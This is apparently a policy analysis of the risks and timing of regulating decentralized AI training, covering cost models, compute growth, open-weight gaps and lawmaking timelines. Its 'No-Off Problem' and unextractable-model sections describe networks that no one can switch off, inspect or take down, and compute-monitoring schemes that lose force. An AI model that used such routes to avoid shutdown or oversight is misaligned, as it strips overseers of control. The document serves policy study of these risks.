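Suppose the rule has a cost C of 1, failing to catch the threat in time has a cost L of 100, and the probability p that the threat arises is 0.2. Acting now then costs 1. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 if the government is certain to catch the threat in time, because it would need the rule only one time in five. Each percentage point of q, the probability of missing the threat, adds about 0.2, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.99 when q is 4%, 1.19 when it is 5% and 2.18 when it is 10%. Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting now only if q is below (C/p − C)/(L − C), which is 4/99, or about 4%, so the government would need at least a 96% chance of catching the threat in time.

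The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions. This table gives the highest q at which waiting is still worthwhile, with C kept at 1:

| Probability of a threat | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

People who fear human extinction are in effect assuming a loss far larger than any in this table, which makes hardly any risk of being late acceptable. The case for waiting is stronger when the restriction costs more. If C were 10 instead of 1, with a loss of 100 and a 20% chance of a threat, waiting would be worthwhile up to a q of 44%.

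Monitoring reduces the expected cost of waiting by lowering q. If it cuts q from 10% to 2% in the original example, that cost falls from 2.18 to 0.60. Without monitoring, the government would do better to act now, at a cost of 1, so monitoring is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.40. If it costs 0.3, for example, waiting costs 0.90 in total, slightly less than acting now.

But a government can fail either by not noticing a threat or by noticing it and responding too late. If it overlooks 2% of threats and responds too late to 10% of those it sees, q is about 12%, and even perfect monitoring would lower it only to 10%. Lowering it further would require faster action. Agreeing on triggers in advance would help, as would starting early on measures with long lead times.

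The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **False alarms:** Monitoring may lead a government to adopt the rule when there is no threat. If this happened in a quarter of the cases without a threat, the limit on q in the original example would fall from 4% to 3%.
- **Rules that do not work:** An early rule may fail because its authors did not know what form the technology would take. If it failed to stop one threat in ten while a later, better-informed rule stopped them all, the limit would rise to 14%. If both rules had the same weakness, it would be 4.5%, so general doubts about enforcement make little difference to the timing.
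- **Changing costs:** A later rule could be cheaper because officials can aim it better, or more expensive because more people have joined the networks and would have to comply.
- **Who pays:** The model adds up all costs, although volunteers and researchers may bear most of C while the whole public bears L.

It also treats waiting as a single decision, whereas a government can reconsider every year. The chance of acting too late is small while volunteer networks are far from building anything dangerous, and it grows as they get closer. A government that is right to wait this year could therefore be wrong to wait a few years from now, even if its monitoring has not gotten worse.

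## The case for leaving decentralized training alone

Some people think governments should have no special rules for decentralized training. They argue that it could reduce a few companies' control over AI, that it adds little danger because anyone can already download powerful models, and that better defenses would protect the public more than limits on who may train. Some add that early rules could entrench large companies or push training abroad. The arguments about danger and defenses come mostly from people writing about AI in general. Many of the people who promote decentralized training are building it or investing in it.

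### A counterweight to large companies

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that decentralization would lower the risks of frontier AI. Alexander Long has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he founded Pluralis Research, which had raised $7.6 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

Long writes that only a handful of companies and countries can afford to train a frontier model, and he expects companies to stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. He proposes that people pool their computers and receive part ownership of the model in return. He considers payment essential. At its peak in 2020, the volunteer science project Folding@home had less than a hundredth of the computing power of the chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin miners, who earn money, used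 about 70 times as much electricity as those chips would. But mining is much easier to divide than training, because miners can work independently.

Long thinks shared ownership would spread influence as well as money. If most students learned from AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies could shape how a generation thinks about politics and economics. Small countries that cannot afford their own frontier model could contribute computers to a shared one and have a say in its design. The training data and methods would also be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws.

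It is less clear that control of such a network would stay spread among many people. Long accepts that contributors with more computing power would have more influence and that large data centers could join too. A rich company could therefore acquire a large share of the model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a 72-billion-parameter model that their company, Covenant AI, trained on a permissionless network. In practice, the project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, data-center equipment that few individuals own.

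Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique that decentralized projects invent. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, claims instead that a decentralized network is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. He heads CoinFund, an investment firm that specializes in blockchain companies.

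### Training on private data

Decentralized methods could also use data that people will not hand over to an AI company, such as private conversations, security camera recordings and measurements from cars. Kryś and colleagues explain that the data's owners could train a copy of the model on their own machines and share only the resulting changes to it. Such models might suit local needs better, and countries could work together without sending data across borders.

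This technique is called federated learning, and it can run on a network that has an owner. For example, a group of hospitals could use it under a named organizer. Long notes that it usually relies on a central server and assumes that participants are honest.

Private data is harder to use in a permissionless network, where strangers have to check one another's work. Covenant AI gave each participant a portion of public web text and tested whether the participant's updates improved the model on it. Nobody could run the same test on data a participant kept secret. The promise of private data is therefore a good reason to exempt federated learning from any rules on permissionless networks, but a weak reason to have no rules.

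### How much danger decentralized models add

The marginal-risk argument compares decentralized models with what people can already download. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1, another decentralized model, scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

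Companies now give away much stronger models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability only 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months.

The gap is also short for hacking, one of the main dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*,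 GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI.

At present, banning volunteer networks would therefore take almost no dangerous ability away from criminals.

That could change without a network training a frontier model from scratch. A network could download a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further to improve its hacking skills. Kryś and colleagues consider this kind of further training particularly well suited to decentralized networks. The early results were not impressive. In a later comparison, INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model Prime Intellect had started from, though Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether decentralization was the cause.

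The argument also depends on companies continuing to release strong models. If they stopped, Kryś and colleagues warn, decentralized training could become a more important way for powerful AI to spread. Long expects companies to stop. If he is right, decentralized networks could eventually offer abilities people cannot get from a free download, so his forecast is hard to combine with the marginal-risk argument. Governments could also end the releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favors open models, reports that Washington debated a ban in mid-2026 and decided against it. Copies of existing models would survive a ban, but they would fall further behind the frontier each year.

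### Strengthening defenses instead

Even if decentralized models became more dangerous, restricting them might be a poor way to protect people. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a compute threshold becomes outdated whatever officials do. If they leave it alone, cheaper chips bring more small developers under the law, and if they raise it, they miss capable models because training keeps getting more efficient. Ball points out that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

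Ball uses "decentralized training" to mean one developer using several data centers, and he considers a network of millions of home computers unlikely. He concludes more broadly that governments should assume they cannot control AI and should build institutions that can cope with it, because attempts at control may drive development underground. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller goes further. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he calls AI computing power "just distributed computing" and considers controlling all distributed computing unrealistic at best.

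Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) what governments could do instead of trying to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Her argument concerns any fixed ability that criminals might misuse, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, though she does not discuss decentralized training. She argues that the first model with such an ability may need a huge data center, but a much cheaper system can match it within a few years. Keeping the ability from spreading would therefore require more and more intrusive surveillance.

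Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments could help power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. She would also delay the spread of some abilities to give defenders more time.

For now, companies that release open-weight models determine how long that buffer lasts. AISI found that for hacking, it had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Covenant-72B appeared in 2026 with scores close to those of a 2023 model, so stopping projects like it would not have given defenders any extra time. This is a strong reason to spend public money on defenses before policing volunteer networks.

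The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), again about AI in general. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and that if everyone relies on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect every user. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

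Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the common practice of weighing AI policies by the estimated probability of catastrophe. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI disasters, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They believe a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who fears extinction could answer that doing nothing also relies on a guess about the risk.

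*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares AI with encryption software. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The essay treats a measure as more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on decentralized training today would have at least the first two features.

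But supporting resilience does not mean supporting inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. Toner says her argument does not cover the danger of losing control of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

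Somebody also has to build the defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming", because the work requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the benefits of widespread AI as immense but warns of danger if societies lack enough safeguards or resilience. A government that cites resilience as its reason for leaving decentralized training alone should be able to show that it is funding those defenses.

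### The No-Off Problem

The main objection to leaving decentralized training alone is that nobody may be able to stop a network that has no owner. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. The operator of a data center can switch off a dangerous model, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its parts. If the model were persuasive or profitable enough, it could attract new participants to replace those who left, and people who earned money from it would be reluctant to leave.

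Long suggests that, in an emergency, a government could ruin a training run if participants put down a deposit and lose it only when a random check finds that they submitted bad work. The government could join many times, submit bad updates and accept the loss of its deposits. This would no longer work if the network could check every update accurately and with little computation, and the only remaining option might then be to disrupt the physical communication lines. Better checks would therefore make a network more reliable for its users and harder for a government to stop.

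Existing networks still have weak points. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare storage, and a validator chose which updates to use. Cutting off the storage or the validator could probably have halted the training, but it would not have recalled the versions of the model that Covenant AI published.

Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful open-weight model for many users still takes expensive chips, usually in data centers where officials can intervene. If a decentralized network ran the finished model as well as training it, officials could lose that opportunity. Volunteers in the Petals project have already run a 70-billion-parameter model together, though slowly, at up to six tokens (word fragments) per second.

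Long nevertheless concludes that decentralization would reduce risk overall. He lists dangers it might lessen, including concentrated power, secret flaws and competition between companies, but he does not estimate how much they matter compared with losing the ability to turn a model off. A reader who worries more about uncontrollable AI than about powerful companies could therefore use the same paper to argue for regulation.

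### Models that no participant can copy

Long's plan to pay contributors works only if they cannot copy the finished model and sell access to it themselves. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The researchers all work at Pluralis Research, whose *A Third Path* presents the idea as a way for a model to be open to contributors and still earn money.

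The network splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each participant only one. A participant could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under different names, so the network keeps changing how neighboring stages fit together. In a simplified example, one stage might multiply its output by three while the next divides its input by three, which leaves the final answer the same. Later, the network adds another pair of changes, such as multiplying and dividing by five. Someone who combines an old copy of the first stage with a new copy of the second then gets the wrong answer.

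The real method uses matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If V is the last matrix in one stage and U is the first in the next, the participants choose a random matrix T, replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then discard T. The two changes cancel out because VT × T⁻¹U = VU.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and found almost no effect on their performance. They also combined mismatched stages of the larger model and tried to repair the result with further training. The repair took at least about 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch. That would deter most thieves but falls short of the standard in Long's 2024 paper, which required copying to cost more than training a new model. The tests simulated a network on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants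 are honest.

Supporters can reasonably call decentralized training a safeguard if no participant ever holds the full model. Anyone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can remove its protections and pass on the altered version. To change a model split across a network, people would have to persuade the network's participants, who could refuse. The participants could also monitor how people used the model and correct problems after release.

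The same design could make the No-Off Problem worse. A regulator who seized one participant's computer would obtain only a fragment of the model, and the network would keep other copies of that fragment. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the model's weights, which would prevent some safety tests. They add that the method could help people offer harmful AI services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". Long counts the public training data and code as an advantage, but these would not fully replace access to the weights, which researchers also examine to learn about a model.

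Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements that outsiders can check. This might work well against customers who misuse the model, but it would be less dependable if the model itself had to be shut down, because the participants would lose their income from it.

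## How far behind decentralized training is, and how fast it is growing

How soon governments need to act depends on when decentralized networks could train a dangerous model. In a detailed 2025 study, Epoch AI concluded that these networks can probably overcome the technical obstacles to training at the frontier's scale, but are unlikely to gather enough computing power to do so this decade. Since then, developers have carried out several new decentralized training runs, and Anthropic has disclosed that many of its leading models used less computation than outsiders had assumed.

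### How Epoch AI estimated the gap

Researchers estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

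Epoch AI compared INTELLECT-1 and two other large decentralized runs, Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model and Nous Research's Consilience 40B, with the biggest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. The decentralized run that used the most compute, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was about 1,000 times behind the frontier, which puts the frontier at around 6 × 10^26 FLOP. INTELLECT-1, which used the least, was about 10,000 times behind.

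Decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch AI converts to about 20-fold a year. The annual rate depends on the dates used, since the same total growth works out to 20-fold a year over about 4.4 years but about 14-fold a year over five full years. The frontier had recently grown about fivefold a year.

If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. The time to catch up is:

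t = log(F/C) / log(g/f)

Here F is the size of the largest frontier run, C is the size of the largest decentralized run, and f and g are their respective yearly growth factors. If F is 1,000 times C, f is 5 and g is 20, decentralized runs would catch up in 5.0 years. Epoch AI's answer is 5.5 years, presumably because it used unrounded figures. Either way, the date would be around 2031.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to prevent this. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to reduce traffic: its machines exchanged updates every 100 steps and rounded the numbers to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut it by another factor of four, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Because a larger model also needs proportionally more text, computation grows with the square of the model's size, and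 the run could use about 64 times as much. Sending updates in the background while the chips keep working might allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though developers have not yet tested many of the methods together or at scale.

Decentralized training also seems to reduce model quality only modestly so far. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation.

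### How large a network could become

If bandwidth is manageable, the main limit is how many chips people will contribute. In late 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and even the largest data centers held less than 2% of them. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably had under half of the world's AI computing power.

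The rest is not necessarily idle, and its owners may have more profitable uses for it. The leading developers could also acquire a much larger share within a few years. That would leave less for decentralized networks, but it could also slow growth at the frontier, because companies could then expand only as fast as manufacturers made new chips.

Epoch AI looked at two earlier decentralized projects to estimate how much computing power a network might realistically gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. This calculation assumes that volunteers' machines would work as efficiently on training as on simulating proteins, which is much easier to divide into independent jobs.

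The higher ceiling is based on the Bitcoin network. Epoch AI multiplied the network's total mining speed by one mining company's cost per unit of speed to estimate that the network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data center drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin mining chips cannot train AI models, so this figure shows only how much people might invest in a network that pays them.

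According to Epoch AI, these ceilings leave room for decentralized runs to grow 50- to 5,000-fold, enough for the current pace to last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a network would use up even the 5,000-fold margin in 2.8 years. It would hit the ceiling long before it caught up. After five years of 20-fold growth, the largest decentralized run would use about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 600 times the Bitcoin ceiling. Cheaper chips will raise that ceiling, but probably not by that much in five years. The catch-up date is therefore a useful summary of the two trends but a poor forecast.

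### The runs of 2026

Developers often advertise a decentralized model by its number of parameters. This can be misleading, because computation also depends on how much text the model sees. The table applies the multiplication rule to the best-known runs:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (late 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors |
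| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable data-center chips |
| Orion-100B (June 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | One company, on rented chips |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly with consumer chips |

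Covenant-72B shows how quickly the communication methods have improved. Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates, which were compressed more than 146-fold, although the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1. K2, a data-center model of similar size, used slightly more computation and scored slightly lower on MMLU, but did better on several other tests. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data, but it gives no sign of a large penalty for training over the internet.

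Finding participants was harder. The network accepted updates from at most 20 participants at a time and averaged 16.9. Covenant AI once had to lengthen its training schedule because too few people were taking part.

The network may also have been slower than Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10^17 effective operations per second, which is about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data center. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes. With 20 participants, that is about 8 × 10^16 useful operations per second, which would make the data center almost 4,000 times as fast. Epoch AI's figure may reflect what the chips could do in theory.

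Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used by far the least computation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest distributed training run over the open internet to the company's knowledge, but it used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages, ran three copies on 48 rented chips in five American data centers, and stopped after about two days to save money. At the run's average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, the same machines would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

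The method worked fairly well in Orion-100B, a test run in which the chips trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached in one place. Cruz argues that splitting a model is the only practical way for a decentralized network to reach the frontier. If every participant must hold a full copy, few people can afford to join, and adding participants helps less and less after the first couple of dozen. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed chips that rent for about $50 an hour, while each machine in Orion-100B used a single chip that rents for $1.25 an hour. But Macrocosmos has not yet opened a run the size of Orion-100B to outsiders or to less reliable, mixed hardware.

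Company tests of this kind, including Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, show what the methods can do under good conditions, but they provide little evidence of how many chips an open network can attract. Epoch AI notes that large companies have their own reasons to study these methods, such as using older hardware and coping with machine failures.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence about open networks. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run by 330 machines, most with consumer chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network kept working, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional system using H100 chips. The finished model predicted text almost as well as a version trained conventionally.

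Even so, the run used less than half as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024. To reach 10^25 FLOP in the same 40 days, Pluralis would need almost 400 times as much hardware, or about 130,000 similar contributors. Pluralis made joining a training run much easier for ordinary people, but did not bring decentralized training closer to the frontier in scale.

A conventional project can overtake all of these networks with one large donation. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Only those 23 billion count toward the computation, so training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power. The project is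 open in that anyone can follow the training live, but it does not pool volunteers' computers. Open Athena launched the run in September 2026 and expected the main phase to finish on December 1.

Startups that promote decentralized training sometimes use data centers too. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project than INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting.

### Growth since INTELLECT-1

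Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and appeared about 16 months later. That is a growth rate of 4.7-fold a year, much closer to the frontier's fivefold than to Epoch AI's 20-fold. If decentralized training and the frontier both grew fivefold a year, decentralized runs would become much larger but remain the same multiple behind.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind in both parameters and computation, but Consilience 40B may have used more computation. They compare Covenant-72B with a version of Consilience 40B from that model's first run, after 1.2 trillion tokens, and describe the Consilience project as still under way. The top of Epoch AI's range for 2025 is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Covenant-72B used. That figure most likely comes from Consilience 40B, which would have needed about 2.5 trillion tokens to reach it, while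 the 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model would have needed more than 12 trillion.

If Consilience 40B did reach 6 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2025, the record grew tenfold in 13 months, or about eightfold a year. Covenant-72B then did not beat it. Either way, recent growth is well below 20-fold a year.

Growth may be slowing further. Starting from Covenant-72B, growth of 20-fold a year would lead to a run of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, and fivefold growth would lead to one of 1.6 × 10^24. Neither Orion-100B nor Pluralis-8B came near those figures. If no larger run finishes by the end of the year, growth over the two years since INTELLECT-1 will have been about threefold a year, whichever model holds the record.

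These rates are based on very few runs, so a single project could change them. A decentralized run as large as Marin's would bring the two-year average back above fivefold. The 20-fold rate covers a longer period but starts from tiny experiments, which are much easier to scale up than runs that already need hundreds of expensive chips. For planning, fivefold is a reasonable middle estimate, with threefold as the slow case and 20-fold as the fast case.

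### Anthropic's disclosure

The size of the frontier is uncertain too. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which gives data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use this measure to agree on limits.

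*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan also said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that it spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that the model did not reach the 10^26 level.

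Covenant-72B therefore used about 200 times less training compute than a model at 10^26 FLOP, and the gap is smaller for any Claude model that used less than that. Both gaps are much smaller than Epoch AI's thousandfold gap. But "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most capable models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put Covenant-72B about 600 times behind. He thinks Anthropic will begin training its next larger model in January 2027 and expects it to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

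EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the current frontier higher, at about 10^27 FLOPs, or about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. The gap thus ranges from 200-fold or less to about 2,000-fold, depending on which company models are compared.

The disclosure also weakens the evidence that computation predicts ability. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, which let developers get more from each operation. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model greatly after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings varied, so small differences in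 score mean little.

### What the disclosure means for oversight

backslashN calls the news "really bad" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computation. One of these, known as Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances. Its supporters consider this safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances for a dangerous model. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, many more clusters are large enough, and some of them may be outside any monitoring system.

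Another LessWrong user, 2001zhaozhao, concludes more narrowly that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's planners assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long but could still gain some time.

Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. Governments can still find the necessary clusters if only models stronger than these are dangerous, but the margin is much smaller if existing models are already dangerous enough.

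The disclosure is less alarming than it first appears, because volunteer networks would need Anthropic's methods as well as 10^26 FLOP, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. A network that copied those methods could still gain less from them at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, because many innovations help little in small runs and more as runs grow (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25.

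A well-funded organization that wanted to hide a training run would benefit more, because it could hire experienced researchers and buy enough chips to use their methods fully. If an agreement like Plan A forced companies to publish their methods, volunteer networks would gain access to them too, and monitoring would become both more important and harder.

The disclosure also creates a problem for existing compute thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law, counting only their own training. A decentralized network with equally good methods could match them without crossing it.

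### Distance to a danger level and distance to the frontier

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from measuring two different distances. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, uses the distance to the frontier when he objects to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes, he argued on November 30 that the threshold would burden developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that the training compute of many Claude models exceeds the threshold by less than a factor of ten.

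The gap between decentralized training and the frontier matters for competition and for judging the marginal risk that decentralized networks add. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a company has built a better one. For that kind of harm, the relevant gap is between the compute used in the largest decentralized run and the compute needed to train a model with the dangerous ability.

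Nobody knows what that amount is, so the table uses 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as examples. It gives the number of years after Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, at which decentralized runs would reach each level:

| Growth of decentralized runs | Fixed level of 10^25 | Fixed level of 10^26 | Frontier now at 10^26, growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.8 | 4.9 | Never |
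| Fivefold a year | 1.9 | 3.3 | Never |
| 20-fold a year | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

At fivefold growth a year, the networks would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029, but they would be no closer to the frontier than they are today, so a government that tracked only that gap would miss their growth. At 20-fold growth a year, they would reach 10^25 in about March 2027 and could catch the frontier in early 2030. But the frontier would then be at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, well above Epoch AI's Bitcoin ceiling.

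Computation at the frontier might also grow more slowly if companies relied more on better algorithms. If it stayed at 10^26, the last column would match the one before it, and the networks would catch up at any of the three growth rates. They could still lag in ability if their methods were worse.

Algorithmic progress shortens the distance to a danger level even when runs stay the same size. If D is the computation needed for a dangerous ability today and a is the factor by which it falls each year (about 3, on Scher and colleagues' estimate), the time to reach it is:

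t = log(D/C) / log(g × a)

With D at 10^26 and a at 3, a network growing fivefold a year reaches the dangerous ability in 2.0 years instead of 3.3, and one growing 20-fold a year reaches it in 1.3 years instead of 1.8. A network that never grew would take 4.9 years. These figures assume that networks can use the new methods as soon as companies can and gain as much from them. If the methods stay secret or work best in large runs, the true dates fall between these and the ones in the table.

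Algorithmic progress does not narrow the gap to the frontier in the same way, because companies use the better methods too. The gap stays the same if everyone benefits equally and grows if companies benefit first. Decentralized networks could therefore fall further behind the leading companies in ability while still getting closer to a model that is dangerous in itself.

A network as efficient as Covenant-72B's would need about 290 participants, each with eight B200 chips, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But quality falls as participants are added, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate, this run would achieve only as much as a data center run using about a third of the computation. Matching a data center run of 10^25 FLOP would require a larger decentralized run, and at fivefold annual growth, decentralized runs would reach that size about eight months later.

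Money is also a constraint. At the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for eight B200 chips, the 10^25 run would cost about $35 million. That is a large sum for a startup but within reach, since the main decentralized training companies had raised about $145 million in total by 2025. A 10^26 run would cost about $350 million at the same price, more than twice that total. It would also be about five times the Folding@home ceiling, which the 10^25 run stays below. The dates for 10^25 are therefore more believable than those for 10^26, because a network would have to attract far more investment or volunteer hardware to reach 10^26 than any similar AI project has so far.

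These dates are for models that a network trains from scratch. Further training of a downloaded model could stay below 10^24 FLOP even if the result were far more capable than Covenant-72B.

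## What is lost by waiting

If decentralized runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028, which leaves little more than a year to prepare. Governments have rarely moved that fast on AI. A government that waits for a warning sign will have less time left, and whatever measure it chooses will take just as long to put in place.

### Laws and agency rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, and legislators worked out most of those duties after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They adopted the Act on June 13, 2024, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The duties began in August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. They began less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, but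 legislators already had a bill to amend.

California was faster, taking about 23 months from the first bill to a law in effect. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. The delay also changed the content. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which no one could guarantee on a permissionless network, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure.

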